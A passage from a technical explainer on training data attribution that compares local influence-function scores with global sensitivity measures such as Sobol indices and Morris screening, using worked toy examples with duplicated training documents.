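# When local linear attribution misleads about the effect of training data on model behavior

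## What does a local attribution score say about removing training data?

Training data attribution traces a trained model's behavior back to the examples in its training set. An attribution method gives every training example a score for a particular behavior, such as the model's loss (its numerical measure of error) on a test question or the probability that it gives a certain answer. Researchers use these scores to find mislabeled or poisoned data, debug models and estimate what a dataset is worth. Most of these uses assume that a model trained without a high-scoring example would behave differently, by roughly the amount the score predicts.

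The direct way to measure the effect of removing a training example is to delete it, retrain the model and compare the results. Doing this for each of n examples takes n more training runs and covers only single deletions. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets, far too many to retrain on more than a tiny fraction of them. Most attribution methods therefore use the existing model to estimate how its behavior would respond to a very small change in an example's weight, then extrapolate to complete removal. The resulting score is local because it comes from a first-order approximation at or near the trained model.

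### Training as a function of weights

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, treat machine learning as a pipeline: choose data, run a learning algorithm on them, measure the resulting model. Give each training example a weight $w_i$ that multiplies its loss during training. A weight of 1 means that the example counts as usual, and a weight of 0 means that it is absent. Write $A(w)$ for the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that training produces under the weights $w$, and $\phi$ for the measurement. The model output function is then

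$$f(w) = \phi(A(w)).$$

The function takes a list of weights on the training data and returns one number. Ordinary training on the full dataset corresponds to $w = \mathbf{1}$, the vector of all ones.

For a group $S$ of examples, let $\mathbf{1}_S$ be the vector with ones at the members of $S$ and zeros elsewhere. The removal effect, in the notation of Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, is

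$$\Delta(S) = f(\mathbf{1} - \mathbf{1}_S) - f(\mathbf{1}).$$

If $\phi$ is a test loss, a positive removal effect means that the loss rises without the group, so the group was helping.

Training involves random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, so the same data weights can lead to different models. Ilyas and Engstrom fix all of these choices, so $f$ is a true function and the question is about a particular model. Most earlier work instead averages over random seeds, which describes what a training procedure tends to produce.

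### The slope at the full training set

The influence function of example $i$ is the derivative $I_i = \partial f/\partial w_i$ at $w = \mathbf{1}$. Removing the example changes its weight from 1 to 0, a step of −1, so the predicted effect of removal is $-I_i$ to first order. The idea comes from robust statistics in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it into modern machine learning. The derivation is short for a model trained to the minimum of its loss.

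Start with the reweighted objective. Training picks the parameters $\theta^*(w)$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j L(z_j, \theta),$$

where $L(z_j,\theta)$ is the loss on training example $z_j$. At a minimum the gradient (the vector of slopes with respect to the parameters) is zero, and it stays zero as the weights change, because the minimum moves along with them. Differentiating that condition with respect to $w_i$ at $w = \mathbf{1}$ gives

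$$\frac{1}{n}\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta^*) + H\,\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial w_i} = 0, \qquad H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla^2_\theta L(z_j,\theta^*).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, and it describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Solving for the movement of the parameters and applying the chain rule to $\phi$ yields

$$I_i = -\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta\phi(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i,\theta^*).$$

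Read from right to left, the formula starts with the example's gradient, which gives its pull on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters, and the gradient of the target converts that into a change in the measured number. Koh and Liang get the same result by adding a small extra weight ε to one example and setting ε = −1/n to remove it.

The inverse Hessian accounts for how much the other training examples limit the change in the model's parameters when one example is removed. When Koh and Liang left it out for a simple classifier separating handwritten 1s from 7s, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful and every other image harmful. When they included it, many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image. They also tested the full formula on a logistic regression (a linear classifier with a convex loss)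 trained on 55,000 images of digits. They removed each of the 500 highest-scoring images in turn and retrained the model, and the predicted changes in test loss closely matched the real ones. This model fits the assumptions behind the formula, which are a strictly convex, twice-differentiable loss and parameters at its unique minimum, but neural networks generally meet none of them.

For a group, the first-order prediction is the sum of the members' predictions:

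$$\Delta(S) \approx -\sum_{i \in S} I_i.$$

This additive prediction requires no further hypothesis about how examples combine, because a first-order expansion has no term in which two weights appear together. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) point out in *TRAK* that expanding to first order in the weights is exactly equivalent to assuming additivity. This is convenient because n scores yield a prediction for each of the 2ⁿ subsets. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) give one exception in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. If the measured quantity is the loss on the removed examples themselves, the target changes with the group, so the scores are no longer additive.

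### A curve and its tangent

Even a one-parameter model shows the problem. Suppose nine identical training examples each pull a parameter θ toward 1, while a fixed penalty pulls it toward 0. If each example has weight $w$, training minimizes $9w(\theta-1)^2 + \theta^2$, and the solution is $\theta = 9w/(9w+1)$. The measured output is θ itself.

| Common weight w | Output after retraining | Prediction from the slope at w = 1 |
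|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.75 | 0.871 | 0.878 |
| 0.5 | 0.818 | 0.855 |
| 0.25 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| 0.1 | 0.474 | 0.819 |
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.810 |

The slope at $w = 1$, correctly measured, is 0.09. It predicts that removing all nine examples will lower the output by 0.09. The output actually falls by 0.90, ten times as much, and most of that fall happens at low weights, far from $w = 1$.

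The same scores are nearly right for removing a single example. Each of the nine has an influence of 0.010, and removing one lowers the output by 0.011. The drop is small because the other eight compensate for the missing example. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) raises this as a general objection to leave-one-out questions, because deleting one of several near copies may change nothing even though the copies together matter a great deal. The nine separate removal effects add up to about −0.10, while the joint effect is −0.90. The remaining −0.80 is the interaction, which is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects.

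This curve is smooth, but Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard training routines are not, so a small change to one weight changes the slope drastically. No additive method predicts well for those routines, though engineers can often make a routine smooth by modifying it slightly.

### How the estimators get their numbers

The Hessian of a large network is too large to invert directly, and if the network has not converged, it may have no usable inverse. Hessian-based methods replace it, commonly with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the negative curvature, plus a damping term that makes the result invertible. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, review two ways of computing with this substitute. LiSSA cuts off an infinite series, and EK-FAC breaks the matrix into small factors layer by layer.

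TRAK, by Park and colleagues, is the best-known gradient-projection method. It treats the network as a linear function of its parameters near their final values, compresses each example's gradient with a random matrix, and applies a known formula for logistic regression to the compressed gradients. It then averages over several models and sets the smallest scores to zero.

Trajectory methods use information from throughout the training run, not only from its endpoint. Pruthi and colleagues' TracIn takes the dot product of the training example's gradient and the test example's gradient at a series of saved checkpoints, multiplies each by the step size and adds them up. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced SOURCE, which divides the run into segments and approximates the derivative through each. Six checkpoints were enough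 in the paper's experiments. Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC computes the exact derivative by differentiating through every recorded step, which takes about as much compute as another training run for each measured output.

Linear datamodels are additive but not local. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) trained 300,000 image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10 (a standard collection of 50,000 small training pictures), and fitted a linear regression that predicts a model's output from which examples were in its training set. Each coefficient reflects an example's average effect when half of the others are missing. In the nine-copy model, if each copy enters the training set with probability one half, such a regression gives each copy a coefficient of about 0.044. This is more than four times its influence, because there are often few other copies in the training set to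 make up for its absence.

### Scoring the scores

To compare methods, researchers mostly use the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which Park and colleagues proposed. Their procedure runs as follows.

1. Draw 100 random subsets of the training data, each half the size of the whole.
2. Train five models on each subset with different random seeds, measure the output of interest on a test example, and average over the five.
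3. For each subset, add up the attribution scores of the examples in it. The sum is the predicted output, up to a constant.
4. Compute the Spearman rank correlation between the 100 predictions and the 100 measured outputs. A value of 1 means that both put the subsets in the same order, and 0 means no relation.
5. Repeat for 2,000 test examples and average.

Chen and colleagues express the score in terms of removal: they delete a random fraction of the data and compare the predicted changes with the actual ones. Summing over the remaining examples gives the same ranking as subtracting the sum over the removed examples, because the two results differ only by a constant.

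The LDS compares only the rank order of predicted and true outputs, so it ignores the size of the effect. In the nine-copy model, the additive prediction and the true output both order subsets by how many copies they contain. The LDS is therefore 1, even though the scores misestimate the effect of removing all nine copies by a factor of ten. A high LDS supports claims about which of two random subsets would leave the output higher. It does not support claims about how much the output would change, and even less so for a deliberately chosen group. Removing less data also makes the LDS a much easier test of linearity. Park and colleagues leave out half of the data, while Ilyas and Engstrom leave out only 1%.

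### Three kinds of error

An additive prediction may fail because the derivative is wrong, because the score measures a different quantity from the one wanted, or because a correct derivative is extrapolated too far from the point where it was computed. This distinction follows an error analysis in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022), which splits the gap between influence estimates and retraining into five parts.

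A local attribution score can mislead because the derivative is computed inaccurately. Bae and colleagues' 2022 paper uses the term "solver error" for the error from approximating the inverse Hessian. Cutting a series short or compressing gradients also introduces this kind of error, which can be large. On CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data removed, Ilyas and Engstrom report an LDS of 0.96 for the exact derivative and about 0.25 for earlier methods.

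Three of the five parts of the mismatch between influence estimates and leave-one-out retraining arise because the two measure different things. Bae and colleagues (2022) call these parts "gaps" because they don't come from mistakes in the calculation. First, an influence estimate describes what would happen if training resumed from the final parameters, whereas the removal effect involves training from scratch. Second, damping acts as a penalty for moving away from those parameters. Third, if training stopped early, part of the change from retraining comes from training for longer. These gaps accounted for most of the mismatch in the networks that Bae and colleagues tested.

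People can also misinterpret what a score measures. TracIn attributes the fall in test loss during a training run to individual examples, which is different from estimating the effect of removing them. A score averaged over seeds doesn't describe any particular model. Some people also take a high score as a sign that the example contains the behavior in question. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested that interpretation on GPT-2-type language models in *Under the Influence*. They trained models with and without the sentences that carry a given grammatical pattern or fact, confirmed that the models learned it from those sentences, then checked whether influence methods ranked the sentences highly. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact.

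**The derivative is right, but the step is too long.** The nine-copy model has this error, which the 2022 analysis calls linearization error. The error was small in that analysis, mostly for small removals. Longer training, like removing more examples, can make the approximation less accurate. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) found LDS values of 0.86 to 0.99 for exact derivatives over windows of 100 training steps, and of 0.17 to 0.22 over a full run of a smaller model. But they had to clip the derivative on the full run to stop it overflowing, so the first kind of error may also have contributed to the low values.

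The three are hard to tell apart. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a language model invented facts and asked attribution methods to find the documents behind each one. In one of their two tasks, as the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share that TRAK recovered fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. The drop could reflect a broken estimator, but low scores could also be the correct answer to the leave-one-out question, since removing any one of fifty documents that teach the same fact should change very little. Part of the remedy was to compute scores with a different loss, whose gradient does not vanish once the model is confident, as that of the usual training loss does. The new score is no longer strictly the influence function of the loss the model trained on, but on a separate benchmark it improved results under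 retraining for every method they tried, by a factor of up to 4.9.

A more direct check is to retrain with the same seed and lower the group's weight to, for example, 0.99 instead of 0. If the predicted and measured changes agree at 0.99 but differ at 0, the error comes from extrapolation. If they already differ at 0.99 and training is smooth, the error has another cause.

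## What do Sobol indices and Morris screening measure that a local derivative does not?

Retraining with a group's weight at 0.99 and again at 0 can show whether a prediction failed because the derivative was wrong or because the step was too long, but only for a group that someone already suspects. Engineers who simulate rivers, fuel cells or blood flow have a broader problem, because they want to know which of many uncertain inputs matter anywhere in the plausible range, not only near the current settings. Sensitivity analysis studies how the uncertainty in a model's output divides among its inputs. Most of its methods need only a function that takes a list of numbers and returns one number, so they also apply to the model output function, whose inputs are the weights of the training examples.

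Engineers began with a local approach, which *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) describes as picking a nominal value for every input and computing the partial derivatives there. From the late 1980s, statisticians developed global methods, which vary all the inputs together over their whole ranges. *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models of the pulmonary circulation* (Colebank, Qureshi and Olufsen, 2018) applies both approaches to models of the blood vessels in mouse lungs. It notes that local sensitivities are easy to compute but valid only near the chosen parameter values. Global sensitivities cover a range of values and reveal interactions, but they take more computation, and some of the sampled combinations may be unphysical and make the model fail. *An annotated timeline of sensitivity analysis* (Tarantola, Ferretti and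 colleagues, 2024) reports that local approaches still dominate in practically every discipline.

### Two documents, either of which is enough

Suppose a language model learns to recite a certain password from either of two duplicate documents. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 when the corresponding document is in the training set and 0 when it is not. The output is 1 if the trained model recites the password and 0 otherwise, so

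$$f(x_1,x_2) = 1-(1-x_1)(1-x_2).$$

The output is 0 only when both documents are missing. If the formula also holds for weights between 0 and 1, the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $1-x_2$. At the full training set $x_2=1$, so this derivative is zero, and by symmetry so is the derivative with respect to $x_2$. These zeros are the exact influence functions, and leave-one-out retraining gives zeros as well. The additive prediction for removing both documents is therefore 0, but the true effect is −1, all of it due to the interaction.

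In the nine-copy model the scores were too small by a factor of ten, but they were positive, so someone could still have found the copies by ranking documents by score. Here the two documents rank level with documents unrelated to the password.

### Moving one input at a time

The usual sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time, holding the others at their baseline values, and records the change in the output. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) gives a geometric proof that this explores the inputs badly, and *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) repeats it. Suppose the baseline is the center of a cube with sides of length 1, and each input moves by ½ in either direction. The resulting points lie at the centers of the cube's faces, away from its corners, and all are on the sphere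 that just fits inside. That sphere fills about half of the cube in three dimensions but only a quarter of one percent in ten. Even within the sphere, the analyst samples only points on the lines through the center parallel to the cube's edges.

The volume argument has force because measurements along the cross of lines cannot show whether the inputs interact. Volume itself is a slightly rhetorical measure, since no practical design fills a ten-dimensional cube. Saltelli and colleagues also grant that the cross is enough if the function is linear.

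With training data, the baseline is the full set, which is a corner of the cube instead of its center. Ten documents allow 1,024 possible training sets, and the full set and the ten leave-one-out sets make up about 1% of them. With two documents, dropping one at a time covers three of the four training sets, but it can still miss the effect. If either document alone is enough to produce the behavior, the output is 1 in all three, and the behavior disappears only in the fourth, which contains neither document. Andrea Saltelli gives a similar example in *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (UABDivulga, 2016). A chemical reaction may become explosive at a particular combination of inputs, and an analyst who changes one input at a time will never find it.

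A more accurate derivative does not answer this objection. When Saltelli and colleagues classified published analyses, they counted derivatives at a single baseline as one-at-a-time methods, even those computed efficiently by an adjoint method, which works backward through a computation to obtain all the derivatives together. The exact derivative of Ilyas and Engstrom would also count as one. It gives the correct slope at the full training set but no information about the slope anywhere else.

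Modelers vary one input at a time partly because they then know which input caused the change. They also trust the baseline and prefer to stay near it, and a program is more likely to crash when several inputs change together. Saltelli and colleagues add that varying everything honestly may produce an inconveniently wide range of results. People who study training data have a better reason to stay near their baseline, the full training set, because it produced the model they want to explain.

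### Splitting the variance

Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, contrasts the two approaches by their subject. A derivative at a point $x^*$ concerns the particular solution $f(x^*)$, while a global index concerns the function over the whole box of possible inputs. To define the global index, treat the inputs as independent random variables. Then $f$ splits into a constant, a term for each input, a term for each pair, and so on up to a single term for all the inputs together:

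$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \dots + f_{12\dots n}(x).$$

The constant $f_0$ is the mean output. The term $f_i(x_i)$ is the mean output given $x_i$, minus $f_0$. The term $f_{ij}$ is the mean output given both $x_i$ and $x_j$, minus $f_0$, $f_i$ and $f_j$, so it contains only the joint effect of the two inputs beyond their separate contributions.

By construction, each term averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. Take two different terms. At least one of them contains an input that the other lacks, and averaging their product over that input gives zero. So when one squares the whole expansion and takes the mean, every cross-product vanishes and the variances simply add:

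$$V = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \dots + V_{12\dots n}.$$

Dividing by the total variance $V$ turns these into shares that sum to 1. The first-order Sobol index $S_i = V_i/V$ is the share of output variance that input $i$ explains alone. Equivalently, it is the fraction of the variance that learning $x_i$ would remove on average. The second-order index $S_{ij} = V_{ij}/V$ is the share due to the interaction between inputs $i$ and $j$. The total Sobol index $S_{Ti}$ adds up every share that involves input $i$, alone or with others. If the first-order indices sum to 1, the function is additive over the input distribution. Total indices usually sum to more than 1 because an interaction counts once for each input in it.

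For the two documents the whole decomposition fits on a line. Let each document enter the training set independently with probability $p$, and let $q = 1-p$ be the probability that it is missing. Write $d_i = 1-x_i$, which is 1 if document $i$ is missing and has mean $q$ and variance $pq$. Then $f = 1-d_1d_2$, and replacing each $d_i$ by $q+(d_i-q)$ gives

$$f = (1-q^2) - q(d_1-q) - q(d_2-q) - (d_1-q)(d_2-q).$$

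The two single-document terms each have variance $pq^3$, the pair term has variance $p^2q^2$, and the total is $pq^2(1+q)$. Hence

$$S_1=S_2=\frac{q}{1+q},\qquad S_{12}=\frac{1-q}{1+q},\qquad S_{T1}=S_{T2}=\frac{1}{1+q}.$$

| Probability q that a document is missing | First-order index of each | Interaction share | Total index of each | Output variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 5% | 53% | 0.15 |
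| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 67% | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 82% | 91% | 0.0099 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 98% | 99% | 0.0001 |

When each document is missing half the time, the presence of the first makes a good deal of difference by itself, since the second is often absent. When documents are rarely missing, losing one hardly matters because the other is almost certainly there, and the remaining variance comes from the rare training sets that lack both. In every row, the total index shows that the documents matter, while the derivative at the full set is zero.

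Sobol′ also proved a formula that computes the total index without the decomposition. The total index of input $i$ is half the mean squared change in the output when all inputs are drawn at random and then input $i$ alone is redrawn, divided by the output's total variance. Redrawing document 1 has probability $2pq$ of changing whether it is present, and this changes the output only if document 2 is missing, which has probability $q$. Half of $2pq \cdot q$ is $pq^2$, and dividing by the total variance gives $1/(1+q)$ again.

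Sobol indices also lose information, because squaring removes the signs of effects and interactions. Suppose we replace the duplicates with two documents that produce the behavior only in combination, such as one with the first half of the password and one with the second. Now $f = x_1x_2$, and at $p = 0.5$ the indices are again one third each. But both derivatives at the full set are 1, so the additive prediction for removing the pair is −2, while the true effect is −1. The same Sobol indices can therefore occur when the additive prediction is far too small and when it is twice the true effect.

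### A large share of very little

Engineers often use total indices to decide which inputs they can ignore. An input with a small first-order index may still matter through its interactions. But Sobol′'s results show that if an input's total index is small, fixing it at a randomly chosen value will probably introduce only a small error relative to the variance of the output. For example, in *Towards uncertainty quantification of a model for cancer-on-chip experiments*, Bertoluzza, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used Sobol and Morris indices, along with one-at-a-time plots, to study a model of immune cells moving toward a tumor. They fixed the parameters with negligible impact before fitting the rest to data.

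This rule needs care when removals are rare. At $q = 0.01$, the duplicates' interaction accounts for 98% of the variance, but the variance is only 0.0001. If we add a third document that contributes 1 to the output whenever it is present, that document accounts for 99% of the variance, and each duplicate's total index falls from 99% to about 1%. Someone screening by total index would dismiss both duplicates, even though removing the pair lowers the output as much as removing the third document.

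This also explains why small random removals are an easy test of linearity even when the training set contains duplicates. In a large training set, nearly all of the variance can come from the many examples with nonzero influence, so an additive score can rank random subsets well while being entirely wrong about the duplicate pair. A global index describes what usually happens under the chosen distribution, so it can be small for a combination of inputs that is rare but has a large effect.

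### Morris screening

Variance decomposition takes many runs of the function. In *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (1991), Morris proposed a way to sort inputs with fewer runs. The design still changes one input at a time, but from many random starting points. Radaideh and Radaideh (2019), in *Application of Stochastic and Deterministic Techniques for Uncertainty Quantification and Sensitivity Analysis*, call it the global version of the one-at-a-time method.

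1. Scale every input to the interval from 0 to 1 and divide it into $\ell$ evenly spaced levels, which together form a grid. A common choice is an even $\ell$ with a step of $\Delta = \ell/[2(\ell-1)]$. Four levels then give a step of ⅔, and two levels give a step of 1.
2. Choose a random starting point on the grid and run the function there.
3. Move one input by the step and run the function again. Leave that input where it is, move another, and continue in random order until every input has moved once. This path is a trajectory.
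4. For each move, compute the elementary effect, which is the change in output divided by the change in the input:

$$EE_i(x)=\frac{f(x+\Delta e_i)-f(x)}{\Delta}.$$

Here $x+\Delta e_i$ is the point $x$ with input $i$ raised by the step $\Delta$. A downward move gives the same quantity with the two points exchanged.

5. Repeat from new random starting points, then summarize each input's elementary effects by their mean $\mu$, the mean of their absolute values $\mu^*$, and their standard deviation $\sigma$.

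Each trajectory yields one elementary effect per input for one more run than there are inputs.

For the duplicates, a two-level design makes each step of 1 add or remove a whole document. Starting with neither document, adding the first raises the output from 0 to 1, an elementary effect of 1. Adding the second leaves the output at 1, an effect of 0. Removing the documents one at a time from the full set gives an effect of 0, then 1. Each document's elementary effect is therefore 1 when the other is absent and 0 when it is present. With uniform sampling both values are equally likely, so $\mu$, $\mu^*$ and $\sigma$ all equal 0.5. A local derivative corresponds to one draw from this distribution, taken where the effect happens to be 0.

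*An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models* (Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli, 2007) later added the mean absolute value, $\mu^*$. Positive and negative effects can cancel in the ordinary mean, $\mu$, so an important input may look unimportant. Suppose a document raises the output by 1 when some other document is present and lowers it by 1 when that document is absent. If the two cases are equally common, $\mu$ is 0 and $\mu^*$ is 1. The absolute value loses the direction of the effect, but the analyst can compute both means from the same runs. If both are high, the effect always has the same sign. If $\mu$ is low and $\mu^*$ is high, the sign depends on the circumstances.

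Campolongo and colleagues also used $\mu^*$ for groups, by moving all members of a group in the same step. This takes fewer runs but loses information about the individual members. In the password example, removing both documents from the full set in one step produces an effect of 1, but this helps only if someone has thought to group them.

### Curvature or interaction

The standard deviation $\sigma$ of an input's elementary effects measures how much the input's effect varies across the input space. If $\sigma$ is near zero, the input acts additively and linearly, at least at the points sampled. If $\sigma$ is large, the input acts nonlinearly or interacts with other inputs, and Morris's method can't distinguish between the two.

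Curvature and interaction can produce the same mean and standard deviation of elementary effects. On a four-level grid with a step of ⅔, input 1 can start at 0 or ⅓. If $f = x_1^2$, its elementary effects are ⅔ and 4⁄3, with mean 1 and standard deviation ⅓. If instead $f = \tfrac{2}{3}x_1(1+x_2)$, where $x_2$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the effect of input 1 is ⅔ when $x_2 = 0$ and 4⁄3 when $x_2 = 1$, so the mean and standard deviation are the same. The spread comes from curvature in the first function, which has no interaction, and entirely from interaction in the second, which is linear in $x_1$ for any fixed $x_2$.

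Part of this ambiguity goes away for training data if each document is either included or excluded, but not if documents can have fractional weights. In the first case, each input can only step from 0 to 1, and there is no intermediate level where the function could bend. If the random seed is also fixed, any spread in a document's elementary effects must come from differences in which other documents are included.

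Whether inputs interact also depends partly on how we define them. In the nine-copy model, adding and removing the copies separately gives nine interacting inputs. If a single variable instead sets the common weight of all nine copies, the output is a curve in that variable, which has no other input to interact with. The training procedure produces the same output under both descriptions.

Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, point out that Morris screening also cannot separate interactions between pairs of inputs from those among larger groups, and that it misses features much narrower than its large step. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021), in *The future of sensitivity analysis*, warn that the results of such methods can depend heavily on the step size, and that analysts generally overlook this. Removing a document does have a natural step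 size, though, because it moves the document's weight from 1 to 0.

In tests on known functions, Campolongo and colleagues found that $\mu^*$ ranks inputs much as the total Sobol index does, though Kucherenko and Iooss note that nobody had given a formal proof of the link. For documents that are either in or out, an exact link follows from Sobol′'s redrawing formula:

$$S_{Ti} = \frac{pq}{V}\,\mathbb{E}\big[EE_i^2\big],$$

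as long as the other documents enter with the same probability $p$ in both calculations. In the duplicate example the mean squared effect is $q$, and the formula again gives $1/(1+q)$.

### Averaging squared slopes

Derivative-based global measures keep the derivative but take it at many points. For inputs that vary uniformly between 0 and 1, the main one in Kucherenko and Iooss's survey is

$$\nu_i = \int \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right)^2 dx,$$

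the average squared slope over the whole input space. Squaring prevents slopes of opposite sign from canceling. The measure also bounds the total Sobol index from above:

$$S_{Ti} \le \frac{\nu_i}{\pi^2 V}.$$

A function cannot vary much along a direction in which its slope is small everywhere. Specifically, the variance along one input is at most $1/\pi^2$ times the mean squared slope.

Applying this to the duplicates requires fractional weights, so let each weight be uniform between 0 and 1 and keep the formula for $f$. The slope with respect to document 1 is $1-x_2$, which is 0 at the full set and rises to 1 as document 2's weight falls to 0. Its mean square is ⅓. The output variance is 7⁄144, so the bound on each total index is 0.69. The true value is 4⁄7, or about 0.57.

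The bound is more useful for showing that an input is unimportant than for measuring how important it is. A small $\nu_i$ guarantees a small total index, but a large $\nu_i$ does not guarantee a large one, and the two measures may rank inputs differently for strongly nonlinear functions. In one of Kucherenko and Iooss's test functions, an input with a total index of 0.79 has an upper bound of 3.8, which is uninformative because no index can exceed 1.

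Second derivatives extend the idea to pairs. Kucherenko and Iooss report a result by Roustant and colleagues that the average squared mixed derivative, $\partial^2 f/\partial x_i\partial x_j$, gives an upper bound on the interaction index of a pair. For the duplicates with uniform weights, that derivative is −1 everywhere, including at the full training set. The bound is 0.21, and the true interaction share is 1⁄7, or about 0.14. In this example, the mixed derivative at the full set would have revealed the interaction that the first derivatives miss.

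These derivative-based measures are attractive because an adjoint method can compute all the derivatives at a point with at most four to six times the computation of one run of the function, however many inputs there are. Tarantola and colleagues describe these measures as a bridge between local and global analysis. Using them in data attribution would mean recomputing the exact derivative at other, randomly weighted training sets, with a new training run for each.

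### What the indices depend on

An influence function has one value once the model, the measured output and the full training set are fixed. A Sobol index also depends on a probability distribution over the inputs. In the duplicate example, the function stays the same, but the interaction share rises from 5% to 98% as the removal probability $q$ falls from 0.9 to 0.01, and it is 14% with uniform fractional weights. Saltelli and colleagues list this dependence among the desirable properties of a sensitivity method, since an input that varies widely should count for more than one that hardly varies. In engineering, the distribution often has a physical basis, such as the spread of a river's annual peak flow. Nothing comparable determines how often a document should be missing from a training set. Random halves, as in Ilyas and colleagues' datamodels, correspond roughly to $q = 0.5$, and removals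 of 1%, as in Ilyas and Engstrom's tests, to $q = 0.01$. Anyone who reports an interaction share for training data should also report the removal rate.

The indices depend just as much on which output is analyzed. Iooss and Lemaître analyze a simple model of a river behind a dyke. When the output is the height of the overflow, the first-order and total indices are nearly equal, so the model is close to additive. When the output is the cost of the dyke, which depends on whether a flood occurs, the river's flow rate has a first-order index of 36% and a total index of 48%. The first-order indices of the five inputs sum to 86%, so interactions account for about 14% of the variance in cost.

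*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) gives a starker example, in which the underlying quantity is a sum of three independent inputs and so has no interactions. If the output is instead whether the sum crosses a threshold, and doing so is either very rare or nearly certain, the interaction among all three inputs becomes large. The password example is similar, since at $q = 0.01$ the behavior disappears from only one random training set in 10,000. A yes-or-no measure of behavior can therefore show strong interactions even if the model's underlying tendency toward that behavior responds additively to the data.

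Duplicate documents interact, but they are not correlated inputs in the calculations above. Razavi and colleagues distinguish correlation, which is a statistical dependence between inputs and has nothing to do with the function, from interaction, which means that the inputs' effects on the output do not add. A separate coin toss decides whether each document enters the training set, so the inputs are independent even though the documents contain the same text, and the redundancy is a property of $f$.

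Any dependence between the two documents' presence would come from how someone assembles the data. If both documents are on one website and a crawler collects either the whole site or none of it, the data contains both documents or neither. Each document's presence then predicts the output perfectly, so each has a first-order index of 1. The shares no longer sum to 1 because the variance decomposition requires independent inputs. If a deduplication program always keeps exactly one of the two documents, the output never varies and the indices are undefined. The function is the same in both cases, and removing both documents from the full training set still ends the behavior.

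## How much of a model's dependence on its data is additive?

Suppose someone trains thousands of models on random subsets of one dataset and measures the same output on each. The outputs vary because the training sets do, and additive scores can predict only part of that variation. Fitting a linear datamodel by least squares finds the additive scores that best fit the outputs, so the share of variance they explain is the most that any additive method, including influence functions, can explain on those subsets.

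### What a linear datamodel recovers

Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, worked out which coefficients a linear datamodel approaches as the number of retrained models grows. The notation is that of the duplicate example: $x_i$ is 1 if example $i$ is in the training set and 0 if not, and each example enters independently with probability $p = 1-q$. The output $f(x)$ is an average over random seeds, so it depends only on the data. Harmonic analysis breaks a function into standard pieces that are uncorrelated with one another. Here the pieces are the standardized inclusion variables and their products:

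$$\phi_i(x)=\frac{x_i-p}{\sqrt{pq}},\qquad \phi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}\phi_i(x).$$

Each $\phi_i$ has mean 0 and variance 1. Different products are uncorrelated, for the same reason as different terms of the Sobol decomposition. Every function of the inclusion variables has a unique expansion

$$f(x)=\sum_S \hat f_S\,\phi_S(x),\qquad \hat f_S=\mathbb{E}[f(x)\,\phi_S(x)].$$

The numbers $\hat f_S$ are called Fourier coefficients, and the degree of a coefficient is the number of examples in $S$. The degree-0 coefficient is the mean output.

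An additive predictor contains only a constant and degree-1 terms. All the other terms are uncorrelated with these, so least squares reproduces the coefficients of degree 0 and 1 exactly and can do nothing about the rest. The datamodel's coefficient for example $i$ and its mean squared error are then

$$\theta_i=\frac{\hat f_{\{i\}}}{\sqrt{pq}}=\mathbb{E}[f\mid x_i=1]-\mathbb{E}[f\mid x_i=0],\qquad \text{residual}=\sum_{|S|\ge 2}\hat f_S^{\,2}.$$

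So $\theta_i$ is the average effect of adding example $i$ to a random training set. The mean elementary effect in Morris screening estimates the same quantity if the other examples are included with the same probability.

This is the Sobol decomposition in different notation. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, show that the classical Fourier expansion, which assumes $p = ½$, matches the decomposition behind Sobol indices term by term. For other values of $p$ the terms stay uncorrelated as long as examples enter independently, but under dependence they generally do not. One further step, derived here from these results, gives the datamodel's best possible fit. The Sobol term for a group $S$ is $\hat f_S\phi_S$, and its variance is $\hat f_S^{\,2}$ because $\phi_S$ has variance 1. Dividing the residual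 by the total variance $V$ gives

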